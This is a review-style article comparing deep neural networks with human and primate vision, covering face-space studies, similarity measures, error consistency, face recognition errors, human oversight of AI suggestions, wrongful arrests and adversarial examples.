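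In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019) analyzed recordings from 96 electrode contacts in the brains of 33 patients. These contacts responded more to faces than to places or patterns. The researchers measured how differently the contacts responded to each pair of faces and compared the results with every layer of VGG-Face. Only intermediate layers matched. The early layers and the final, identity-selective ones did no better than chance, and an untrained copy of the network showed almost no match. The result was statistically reliable for two sets of pictures but only a trend for a third, which only 23 contacts covered.

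To find out what the matching layers encoded, the researchers kept the recordings and changed the pictures they gave the network. Removing the background or the colour did not significantly change the match. Replacing each photograph with one of the same person from another angle greatly weakened it. They conclude that these brain areas encode how a face looks in a particular picture more than whose face it is. The evidence is indirect, because the patients never saw the altered pictures. The patients were also asked to spot repeated images, which might have encouraged them to attend to the picture instead of the person.

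A network trained on objects produced a similar match, so the match didn't require training on faces. The result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, whose patients' responses matched the output layer most closely. But different parts of the brain may match different layers. Wang's team recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, while most of the contacts here were in visual cortex.

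In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023) used 707 four-second videos of strangers. Some people arranged the videos on a screen by how similar the faces looked, and others watched them in a brain scanner. The researchers compared both sets of results with three face recognition networks, including one trained with ArcFace.

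The networks' late-intermediate layers came close to the noise ceiling for the arrangements, mostly because people and networks both grouped the faces by gender, age and ethnicity. The best layers of the face-trained and object-trained networks together accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the arrangements, while the final layers, which the training shapes most directly for telling individuals apart, accounted for only 5.4%. When people rated similarity by individual features instead of broad categories, their ratings hardly correlated with the networks' distances.

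The match with the brain was far weaker. In the areas that respond most to faces, the noise ceiling averaged about 0.4, but no layer's correlation exceeded 0.1. The networks shared at most 3% of the reliable variation in the brain's geometry. Object-trained networks matched the brain about as well as face-trained ones, although they were much worse at predicting the arrangements.

The low correlation shows that networks of this kind leave out most of what these brain areas do when people watch a moving face. The brain could still tell individuals apart by the same features as a network, because other factors could have lowered the correlation. People watching a video also follow movement and expression and form an impression of the person, and the researchers averaged each network's activity over the 120 frames of a video, which discarded the order of the frames.

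Brain responses also change over time in ways that a standard network's don't. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that cells in the face areas of macaques respond to any object at first, then quickly switch to responding only to faces. A comparison that averages a cell's response over time would miss this switch.

### Why so many models score alike

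Very different models often tie when ranked by similarity to the brain, which makes it hard to tell from the ranking whether a model's design or training goal matters. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) reported that every design it tested did equally well once the researchers had trained the networks and fitted them to the brain data.

Höfling and colleagues found much the same with 47 newer models and brain scans of ten people watching videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video, scored highest. CLIP, which learns from captions, and a model trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene were close behind. In most visual areas of the brain, several models' scores were too close to the highest to tell apart.

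To separate them, the researchers added a second test. They measured how well one area in one person's brain matched every visual area in another person's brain. The resulting profile was very consistent from person to person. A model that resembles an area should reproduce its whole profile. In this invented example, two models match an early visual area equally well.

| Compared with | Another person's early area | Model X | Model Y |
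|---|---|---|---|
| Early area | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle area | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Late area | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Model X's profile correlates with the brain's at almost 1, and model Y's at −0.24. Model Y matches the late area as well as the early one, which suggests it contains a mixture of features useful for predicting many areas.

None of the real models reproduced the profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA models, which had the best ordinary scores, did poorly in most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may be enough to make a model a good tool for predicting brain responses, but is not enough to call it a model of how the brain works.

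A more favourable explanation for the ties is that capable vision systems all learn some of the same things. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) compared more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different designs and goals. Many dimensions recurred across the networks, and those that recurred most were also the most similar to activity in the human brain. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data converge on one representation of the world. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault treats convergence as the default and looks for the places where brains and networks still diverge.

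A model's layers sometimes match brain areas in order, which provides some support for real similarity. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) used RSA on scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. Early visual areas matched the models' shallow layers best, and a later area towards the side of the brain matched the deepest layers best. A generic overlap wouldn't obviously produce this order. With moving faces, however, Guo, Ma and colleagues found no meaningful correspondence between the order of a network's layers and that of the brain's face areas.

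Models could tie partly because they share dimensions and partly because the scores don't distinguish well between them. If most of a score comes from features that every good vision model has learned, a high score is evidence that a model has learned those features, but weak evidence about the features that set it apart.

### When flexible fitting favours the wrong model

Fitting weights before comparing a model with people almost always raises the model's score. Avitan and Golan tested whether the model that scores highest after fitting is also the closest one. Nobody knows the right answer for human data, so they created artificial data for which they knew it.

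For each of twenty vision models, they used the THINGS judgments to fit a table of weights that transformed the model's representation to predict people's choices. For a layer with 1,000 units, this table has a million weights. They then adjusted *T* so that the model's choices varied as much as people's do.

Next, they used one of the twenty models' answers to the trios in place of people's. They fitted all twenty models to these answers from scratch and checked which one best predicted answers about new images. If the method works, the best predictor should be the model that produced the answers. They repeated this with thirty random selections of images for each model, which made 600 simulated experiments for each amount of data.

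Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. The method did far better and improved with more data, but it never reached 80%, even with more than four million trios. The errors were also systematic. The method tended to pick certain models when another model had produced the answers, and to miss others even when they had produced the answers themselves.

The main cause was that fitting changes a model's geometry. The table of weights can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models that started out different can end up with similar distances. Less flexible fitting preserves more of these differences, which makes it easier to identify the right model, but it predicts people's choices less accurately.

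Real experiments may be harder than these simulations, because the human brain that produced the answers isn't among the candidates. The problem also weakens the case for Daube and colleagues' autoencoders, which predicted people's ratings well only after the researchers fitted weights to those ratings.

A good fit also doesn't show which parts of a network correspond to a brain area. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) tested whether the units that respond most to faces correspond to the fusiform face area. The researchers predicted the area's responses from all the other units, then from the face-selective units alone. The face-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. The same was true of the corresponding units for bodies and places.

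### Textures that predict brain signals

A model can also predict brain activity without using the object in the picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 57 people. They saw 200 photographs from THINGS, along with a version of each that showed only the object and another that kept only its textures, preserving local patterns but no recognisable object. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second.

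In the crucial comparison, the researchers tried to predict the EEG of people looking at the original photographs, using five networks' responses first to those photographs and then to the texture versions. If the predictions depended on recognising the object, the texture versions should have done much worse. They did equally well according to the abstract and marginally worse according to the results section, so removing the objects made little difference.

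The brain signals themselves may mostly reflect texture, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the networks predict EEG for the wrong reason. Loke and colleagues cite Jagadeesh and Gardner, who in 2022 reported texture-like representations of objects in human visual cortex. Their participants could easily pick out a photograph of an object from scrambled images with the same local features. Activity in the brain areas that respond to particular categories didn't separate the real object from the scrambled ones as directly. It contained the necessary information, but the researchers had to apply selective weighting to extract it.

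A network and a visual area could score as highly similar because both encode loose collections of features, even if the person then uses the arrangement of those features and the network doesn't. The shape and texture experiments found a difference of this kind in behaviour. But the EEG result may not apply to recordings from single cells, because EEG blurs together the activity of very many neurons.

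### Predicting the model from the brain

Linear prediction usually runs in one direction, from the model to the brain. A model could score perfectly in that direction and still have many features that the brain lacks, because the fitting can give those features a weight of zero. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Toronto therefore ran the prediction in both directions, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

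York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces and chairs, against natural backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. The brain data came from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the high-level visual area that Wang and colleagues also recorded from.

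Muzellec and Kar report in *Reverse Predictivity* that good models explained about 50% of the variation in monkey neurons' responses, but the neurons failed to predict many of the models' units. To check whether they had recorded too few neurons, the researchers predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, and this worked about equally well in both directions. This result makes a shortage of neurons a less likely explanation, although a model's units might still encode details that unrecorded neurons carry.

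Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that the model units that neurons could predict also predicted how well people and macaques told objects apart, and did so better than the least predictable units. This suggests that the least predictable units reflect a real difference in how models and primates see. Some of them may encode distinctions that the model's training rewarded but that a monkey never needs to make.

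*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions into one score. If *F* is the share of variation explained from model to brain, and *R* the share from brain to model, the score is

$$\frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

A model that scores 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other gets a combined score of 0.17, while a model that scores 0.3 in both directions gets 0.3, even though both have an ordinary average of 0.3. Under this formula, a model with many unmatched features can't score high just by predicting the brain well, but the combined score again doesn't show which features are unmatched.

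### Choosing a measure

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues propose a framework that separates three aims: to *measure* how similar two systems are, to *bridge* them by translating their representations into a shared space, or to *increase* their similarity by changing one of them. These aims require different tools. A flexible map is useful for bridging because it finds whatever two systems have in common, but that flexibility is a problem for measuring, as the simulations with twenty models showed.

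The framework also distinguishes symmetric measures from directional ones. RSA is symmetric, so swapping the model and the brain doesn't change the score. Linear prediction is directional, and Muzellec and Kar's results show how much can depend on the direction. A paper that reports only "alignment with the brain" therefore leaves out information readers need, including the images, the brain area, the kind of recording, how much fitting the researchers allowed and the benchmark.

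Which of these choices are good depends on the purpose of the comparison. How a model achieves its accuracy matters to someone who wants to explain vision, but not to someone who only needs to predict a patient's brain response. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists as divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work.

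To use a model to explain the brain, it helps to know which parts of the brain's response the model misses. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses repeated brain scans to identify the reproducible dimensions of a person's response, then measures how well a model and other people's brains recover each one. A dimension that other brains recover and the model doesn't is a specific mismatch, which an overall accuracy score can hide. The encoding of an object's position may be one such mismatch. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the macaque's inferior temporal cortex encodes position as the viewer perceives it, while current networks do not.

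The choice of images matters as much as the formula, as the tagged horses and the controversial stimuli showed. A stricter test uses a model to design images that control the brain's activity. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that a model can predict neurons well without working as they do. A related study from the Kempner Institute, *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), describes using leading models to create series of images meant to move a neuron's firing to chosen levels. The researchers showed these images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Models that had predicted the neurons' responses about equally well differed in how well their images controlled the firing.

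## Errors people do not expect, and whether they catch them

None of these similarity scores shows which images a model will get wrong, which someone checking its answers most needs to know. A person who fails on the same images as the model will miss many of its mistakes. If their errors fall on different images, the person could correct the model, but only by checking images that look easy.

### Counting shared errors

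*Error consistency* is how far two systems fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Researchers usually calculate it as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two systems agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

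Two systems that are each right on 90% of images would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Over 1,000 images, each system makes 100 errors. By chance, about 10 of those would fall on the same images, but in this example 50 do. Kappa would be 1 if the systems shared all 100 errors and −0.11 if they shared none.

Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one system called a bear a dog and the other called it a car. A stricter measure, *misclassification agreement*, is how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the images they both get wrong.

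### Distorted photographs of objects

In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used error consistency to compare CNNs with people. CNNs with quite different designs largely failed on the same images, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

How much people's and models' errors overlap depends on how hard the pictures are. On clear photographs, people and good models make too few errors to compare, and on badly distorted ones both are guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore measured the overlap at several levels of difficulty. They used an existing set of people's answers to photographs from 16 categories, which covered 65 combinations of distortion type (such as blur, noise or low contrast) and strength.

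A given setting on a blur filter has no equivalent on a noise filter, so the researchers graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean score, distorted} - \text{mean score, undistorted}}{\text{standard deviation, undistorted}}$$

The scores are calculated from accuracies converted to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose people are right on 95% of clear pictures and 73% of blurred ones, which gives log-odds of 2.94 and 0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the score for the blur is (0.99 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.9.

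The distortions fell into four groups, from barely noticeable to so severe that people were guessing. The model comparison excluded this last group. With moderate distortion, CNNs and vision-language models made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures. With severe distortion, the transformers' errors were as human-like as those of the vision-language models, and both made more human-like errors than the CNNs. The CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred and noisy pictures.

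Knowing which distorted pictures one person got wrong was a much better guide to another person's mistakes than to any model's. The models did better on misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both get a picture wrong. With moderate distortion, several models matched people's wrong answers nearly as often as people matched each other's.

These results are limited because only four people saw each combination of distortion and strength, and the models, which include CLIP and older CNNs, date from 2022 or earlier. Xu and colleagues also grouped EfficientNet, a CNN, with the transformers, so their comparison of designs is only approximate.

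### Faces that change sex or race

A face recognition system that almost never fails on ordinary photographs can still declare matches that would surprise people. In July and August 2019, Hancock and colleagues tested six commercial systems, from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++, FaceSoft, FaceX and Kairos. They identified the systems only by number in their results.

The first four tests were designed to be hard for people and used 700 pairs of photographs in all. Some pairs showed male models who looked very different from one shoot to the next, and others showed women with and without heavy make-up. In one test, many pairs showed two Dutch television presenters who look alike. People averaged around 70% correct. The best system made six errors in 700 trials, including one where it failed to find a face.

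The researchers then altered photographs of 132 women and 170 men. To change a face's apparent sex, they calculated the difference in shape and colour between an average man and an average woman, and added slightly more than that difference to the face:

$$\text{altered face} = \text{original} + 1.2 \times (\text{average of other sex} - \text{average of own sex})$$

To change a face's apparent race, the researchers added the full difference between an average White face and an average Black face. They paired each altered picture with an unaltered photograph of the same person taken with a different camera. The first row of the table shows how well the systems separated matching from mismatched pairs in the four ordinary tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often each system declared a match at its manufacturer's recommended threshold.

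| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ordinary pairs | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Men altered to look female | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 42.9% | 99.4% |
| Women altered to look male | 99.2% | 88.6% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 30.3% | 97% |
| Men altered to look Black | 76.4% | 19.4% | 55.8% | 31.1% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Women altered to look Black | 43.9% | 6.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 18.3% |

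System 1, the best on ordinary photographs, also accepted the most altered faces overall. Thresholds explain part of this pattern. System 5 accepted the fewest altered faces, but it also missed many true matches in the ordinary tests, so its threshold was probably strict. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between accepting true matches and accepting altered faces was 0.93 for sex and 0.89 for race. But a lenient threshold can't explain system 1's results, because the system rejected at least 95% of the mismatched pairs in every ordinary test.

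The alterations didn't always work as intended. Kairos's system, which also classifies faces by sex and race, still labelled 41 of the 170 men as male after the researchers tried to make them look female. After they changed the women's apparent race, it labelled 105 of the 132 as male. Either that alteration also made the women look more masculine, or the system was poor at judging the sex of Black women.

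Hancock and colleagues also tested whether the same ordinary pairs were difficult for people and for the systems. They ranked the pairs by how many people got them right and by each system's confidence score, then correlated the rankings.

| | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Between two systems | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Between a system and people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The systems were more like one another than like people, as the object-recognition CNNs had been in 2020. But a correlation of 0.41 is still substantial, and Hancock and colleagues note that people's scores on two different face tasks correlate about as strongly. People and systems agreed more about which photographs of one person were hard to match than about which pairs of different people were hard to tell apart. This fits the results with altered faces, in which the systems still matched faces despite changes that usually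 indicate a different person.

### Whether those matches were errors

The systems were right in one sense, because every altered picture came from a photograph of the same person and the alteration moved each face in a group by the same amount, which preserved the differences between the faces. Hancock and colleagues call the matches "not necessarily wrong, just surprising from a human perspective".

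The change may have mattered so little because of how face networks encode people. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, gender accounted for only a tiny part of a typical unit's activity. If the commercial systems were similar, making a face look male or female would hardly move its embedding. The results also need not conflict with the critical-features experiments, in which Abudarham and Yovel replaced a person's features with other people's. Those edits removed what was distinctive about the person, while a uniform shift towards the other sex mostly preserved it.

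A border guard might still call such a match an error, because they would expect the system to reject a man carrying a woman's passport. But a stranger who steals a passport doesn't have the owner's face with only the sex changed. The closest real case may be a brother using his sister's passport, which the experiment didn't test.

Hancock and colleagues suggest that developers could add a rule to reject any pair whose apparent sex or race differs, but they leave it to public debate whether that would be desirable. The rule could also reject some true matches, because Kairos's system labelled 8 of the 132 women as male in their original photographs.

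Hancock and colleagues do not report testing people on the altered pairs. They think people would reject these pairs, based on earlier research, including an experiment in which observers compared faces along a gradual blend from male to female. Observers judged two faces on opposite sides of the male-female boundary to be more different than two faces that were equally far apart on the blend but on the same side.

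Face recognition has improved since 2019, so the percentages may not describe current products. FAS reports that error rates on pairs of high-quality photographs fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily stop systems from accepting altered faces, since the most accurate system in 2019 accepted the most altered faces.

### Mistakes on unaltered photographs

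Face networks also make surprising matches between real photographs of different people. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested two networks, one of them trained with ArcFace, on 5,460 pairs of photographs of 600 people, with equal numbers of Black, Asian and White men and women. At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs, failing to match two photographs of the same person in 237 and matching two different people in the other 126.

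The researchers showed people all 363 of these pairs and 180 that both networks had got right. Three people, one Black, one Asian and one White, judged each pair without seeing the networks' answers. Their average answer was wrong for fewer than 5% of the pairs showing different people and about 30% of the pairs showing the same person. People could therefore reject nearly all the networks' false matches, although they were less certain about these than about pairs the networks had correctly rejected. They were most certain in rejecting pairs whose faces differed in apparent gender or ethnicity, which are the real counterparts of Hancock and colleagues' altered faces.

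People can still make false matches often. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, they wrongly accepted between 20% and 36% of the pairs showing different people. Hancock and colleagues had looked for people who resembled each other, whereas many of the different-person pairs here were ones that a network had confused. Averaging three answers also hides individual mistakes.

People were more likely to be wrong, or less certain, on the 137 pairs that both networks got wrong than on most of the pairs that only one got wrong. A second network can therefore help a human checker, because people can often correct the errors revealed when the two networks disagree. Both networks were trained on the same set of about ten million photographs, and networks with different training might share fewer errors.

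Error rates also depended on who did the checking. Where a network had made a mistake, the three people checking it agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. White participants were wrong on 10% of pairs of White faces and 45% of pairs of Black faces, while Black participants were wrong on 55% of the White pairs and 4% of the Black pairs. Asian participants did not do best on Asian faces, so the results only partly showed the other-race effect.

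Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues used these answers to simulate a review process. The networks together were right on 93.5% of pairs. Accuracy rose fastest when people first reviewed the pairs with similarity scores near the threshold, where the networks' answers were least certain. Prioritizing pairs on which the networks disagreed raised accuracy further. But the people in this simulation had judged every pair independently, and a real checker often sees the system's answer before deciding.

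### People who see the system's answer

People make mistakes when matching faces even without a system influencing them. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 10% to 20% for matching unfamiliar faces in ideal conditions, even among professionals. Poor images, old photographs, time pressure and faces of another race make people less accurate.

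Suggestions from a system usually improve people's accuracy, but they also lead to mistakes. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann labelled pairs of faces as matches or mismatches and told some people to ignore the labels. People still did better when the labels were right. After a round in which every label was right, they relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when wrong ones appeared.

Carragher and Hancock gave people suggestions from two simulated systems, one much more accurate than the other. People relied more on the better one even when nobody had told them how accurate it was, so they could partly judge its quality. They still did significantly worse when a suggestion was wrong. People with a system's help did not do better, on average, than the system alone in any of the earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues review.

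Kokje and colleagues tested whether better presentation would help. In their first experiment, 94 people compared 192 pairs of faces, divided into four sets. They worked alone on one set and saw suggestions from FaceNet, which was right about 93% of the time, on the other three. For one of these three sets, the researchers told people that the system was 95% accurate, for another they said 70%, and for the third they didn't mention its accuracy. The suggestions were equally accurate in all three sets.

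FaceNet's suggestions raised people's accuracy overall, but people did about 19% worse when a suggestion was wrong than when it was right. They also did worse with wrong suggestions than they did on average without suggestions. Part of this drop may have occurred because FaceNet made mistakes on pairs that people also find hard. Only 14 pairs had a wrong suggestion. Without help, 30 of the 94 people were more accurate than FaceNet. With help, the number was 30, 31 or 40, depending on what the researchers had said about FaceNet's accuracy.

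In a third experiment, the researchers showed people FaceNet's similarity rating alongside its suggestion. People became more certain and slightly more accurate, but no better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

People's errors also depend on how often they see a mismatch. Kokje and colleagues' second experiment varied the share of mismatched pairs from 50% to 5%. The lower share is closer to border control, where impostors are rare. Overall accuracy didn't change reliably, but people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rarer. They were less accurate on mismatched pairs than on matching ones throughout.

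### Good and bad advice on hard pairs

An experimenter can separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the faces by giving different advice about the same faces. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) did this with 320 people in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces, and most then saw a system's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers reversed enough of the system's scores to make it right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. They used a normal set of pairs and a hard set, chosen from pairs that people in an earlier study had been unsure about.

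| Pairs | Accuracy of suggestions | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Normal | 50% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Normal | 5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Hard | 95% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Hard | 50% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Hard | 5% | 0.54 | 0.38 |

On hard pairs, bad suggestions lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, while good ones raised it by 7. On normal pairs, bad suggestions did little harm. Each group had twenty people, whose scores varied widely, so changes of two or three points could be chance.

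The researchers also measured influence by converting the four possible answers to numbers: "no" is −2, "probably not" is −1, "probably yes" is 1 and "yes" is 2. When a suggestion clearly differed from someone's first answer, its influence was

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{suggestion} - \text{first answer}}$$

If someone first answers "probably not", sees the strongest possible "yes" and changes to "probably yes", the influence is 2/3. On hard pairs, influence averaged 0.21 for the system that was almost always wrong and 0.13 for the one that was almost always right. Accurate suggestions agreed with people's first answers more often and left less to change, so this difference doesn't show that people preferred bad advice.

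People rated the accurate systems as more useful than the inaccurate ones after the normal pairs, but about equally useful after the hard pairs. People can apparently judge a system's suggestions only when they could nearly solve the task without it and so need help least.

The order of the mistakes mattered too. In another condition with normal pairs, the system started accurate and got steadily worse. People who didn't know this followed its suggestions more, and their accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.67. When the researchers announced that a different system was taking over, without saying whether it was better or worse, accuracy hardly changed (0.70 to 0.69).

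Nobody would deploy a system that is right 5% of the time, but even an excellent system makes some mistakes, and the checker is there to catch them. If those mistakes are mostly on hard pairs, the checker is likely to accept the system's answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about false matches, because 24 of the 30 pairs in each set showed the same person. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 80%, at least as high as the average of any group in the table.

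One possible remedy is to choose better checkers. Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* describes a 2026 study in which Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues compared commercial and open face recognition systems with 4,000 people. People and systems generally agreed about how similar two faces were. People who were naturally good at recognising faces agreed with the systems at least 15% more often, depending on the system. Greater agreement could mean that both were right more often or that they shared more mistakes, so it doesn't show that talented recognisers would catch more of a system's mistakes.

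### Whether people can foresee the errors

Participants in these experiments never had to predict which pairs a system would get wrong. A direct test would be to show people a pair of faces, have them predict the system's answer, and compare that prediction with the real answer. The evidence that a system's errors surprise people is therefore thin, and most of it comes from how little the errors of people and models overlap.

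That evidence suggests people could predict some errors but not many. Hancock and colleagues' correlations imply that people would do somewhat better than chance if they guessed that a system would struggle where they do. For pairs of images of the same person, a correlation of 0.41 means that human difficulty accounts for about 17% of the variation in how a system ranks the pairs by confidence. For pairs of different people, where false matches occur, the figure is about 7%. These estimates use the average accuracy of many people, and one person's impression of a pair would probably be a worse guide.

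People might do better after practice with a particular system, since Carragher and Hancock's participants learned roughly how reliable each system was. But knowing that a system is wrong 7% of the time isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong. People in the decision-support experiment couldn't even judge the overall quality of the suggestions after thirty hard pairs.

A system's own scores may be a better warning of its errors. In Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' comparison of errors, many of the networks' mistakes had scores close to the threshold, so a checker could find them without knowing which features the networks used. This method would still miss confident mistakes, which people are also least likely to question.

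### Wrongful arrests

A mistaken match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. FAS counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, mostly involving Black people. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 by June, after more cases had become public. The ACLU represents one of the 15, a Florida crabber named Robert Dillon.

Police accused Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to his complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), which gives only his side of the case, a search using grainy surveillance footage returned him as a possible match. A witness who hadn't seen the crime then picked him out of a photo line-up. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer knew that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer and that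 number-plate records showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area, but left both out of the warrant application. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Such arrests are weak evidence that face networks use different features from people, because at least three other causes are present in many of them.

Poor images are one cause of errors. The best system for matching police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa pictures, even though conditions were still fairly controlled. Surveillance footage is often much worse. Police used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face to identify Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. A person comparing the same pictures might have done no better.

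Large databases are another cause. If a system makes a false match with probability *f* in each comparison and the database holds *N* photographs of other people, the expected number of false matches is *Nf*. The Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. With a threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons, a single search would produce about 38 false matches on average. A stricter threshold would reduce this number, but many police searches return a list of the most similar faces even when the suspect isn't in the database, in which case everyone on the list is innocent.

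Police procedure adds errors. Police steered the victim towards Gatlin before the victim identified him, which they later admitted was improper. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, police showed a line-up to someone who had seen only the surveillance video, and they didn't check Williams's alibi. New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the victim described. In another case, a detective thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

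Mistakes in these line-ups may even depend on people and networks agreeing about which faces look alike. The ACLU of Florida complaint says that witnesses picked out the wrongly matched person in more than half of the 15 known cases. It argues that this was predictable, because a search selects someone who resembles the culprit, while police fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the person selected. The innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who picks the suspect seems to confirm the match, but is responding to the same resemblance that produced it.

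If the network had relied on features that mean little to people, the witness would have had less reason to pick that person. The line-up cases therefore look more like errors that people and networks share than like the surprising matches in Hancock and colleagues' experiment. This fits evidence from Abbasi's study that people and systems generally agree about which faces are similar.

However, we would expect shared errors to dominate the known cases even if surprising ones were common. If a search returns someone who clearly doesn't look like the suspect, an officer will probably discard the result, and nobody outside the police will hear about it. An arrest usually happens only after at least one person has accepted the match. We can also learn little from the known cases about how often searches go wrong, because the number of unreported cases is unknown. The Florida database alone handles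 more than 8,000 searches a month.

The racial pattern is the best reason to suspect that the features a network uses contribute to these errors. FAS reports that among the ten best systems in US government tests, false matches were about 23 times as common for West African faces as for Eastern European ones. A network trained mostly on White faces may not have learned the features that distinguish Black people from one another. But the photographs from different countries may also differ in cameras and lighting, and one face recognition company's chief scientist told FAS that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. The other-race effect may also mislead White police officers and witnesses, so people could share this error with networks.

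To isolate the effect of features, researchers would need the original search image and the system's scores from each case. They could ask people who know nothing about the case to compare the suspect in that image with the person arrested, then repeat both the search and the human comparison with a clear photograph of the real culprit. If the system still matched the two faces and people confidently rejected the match, neither the poor image nor the police line-up could explain the difference.

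## Training vision models to match human perception

If a model makes unexpected errors because it uses different features than people do, then making it more human-like should change those errors. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and their results concern three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Agreement* means the model makes the same judgments as people, for example about which objects are alike. *Robustness* means it keeps giving right answers when pictures are altered or unusual. *Predictability* means people can tell in advance when it will be wrong. A model can have one without the others. For example, a model that failed on every picture containing something red wouldn't be robust, but its users could easily predict its failures.

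### Small changes that flip an answer

The best-known unexpected errors are adversarial examples. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. A network correctly recognises an elephant, but confidently calls it a clock after a subtle change that a person might dismiss as a flaw in the image.

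Attackers find such changes by calculation. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, describe the usual method, which is to look for the change δ that does the most damage within a fixed limit:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its label, and *L* is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives *y* a low probability. The limit ε keeps the change small. If ε is 1/255, no pixel value can change by more than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

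*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples come from real patterns in photographs, whereas many researchers had treated them as accidents of high-dimensional mathematics or of limited training data. Training rewards a network only for getting labels right, so the network learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

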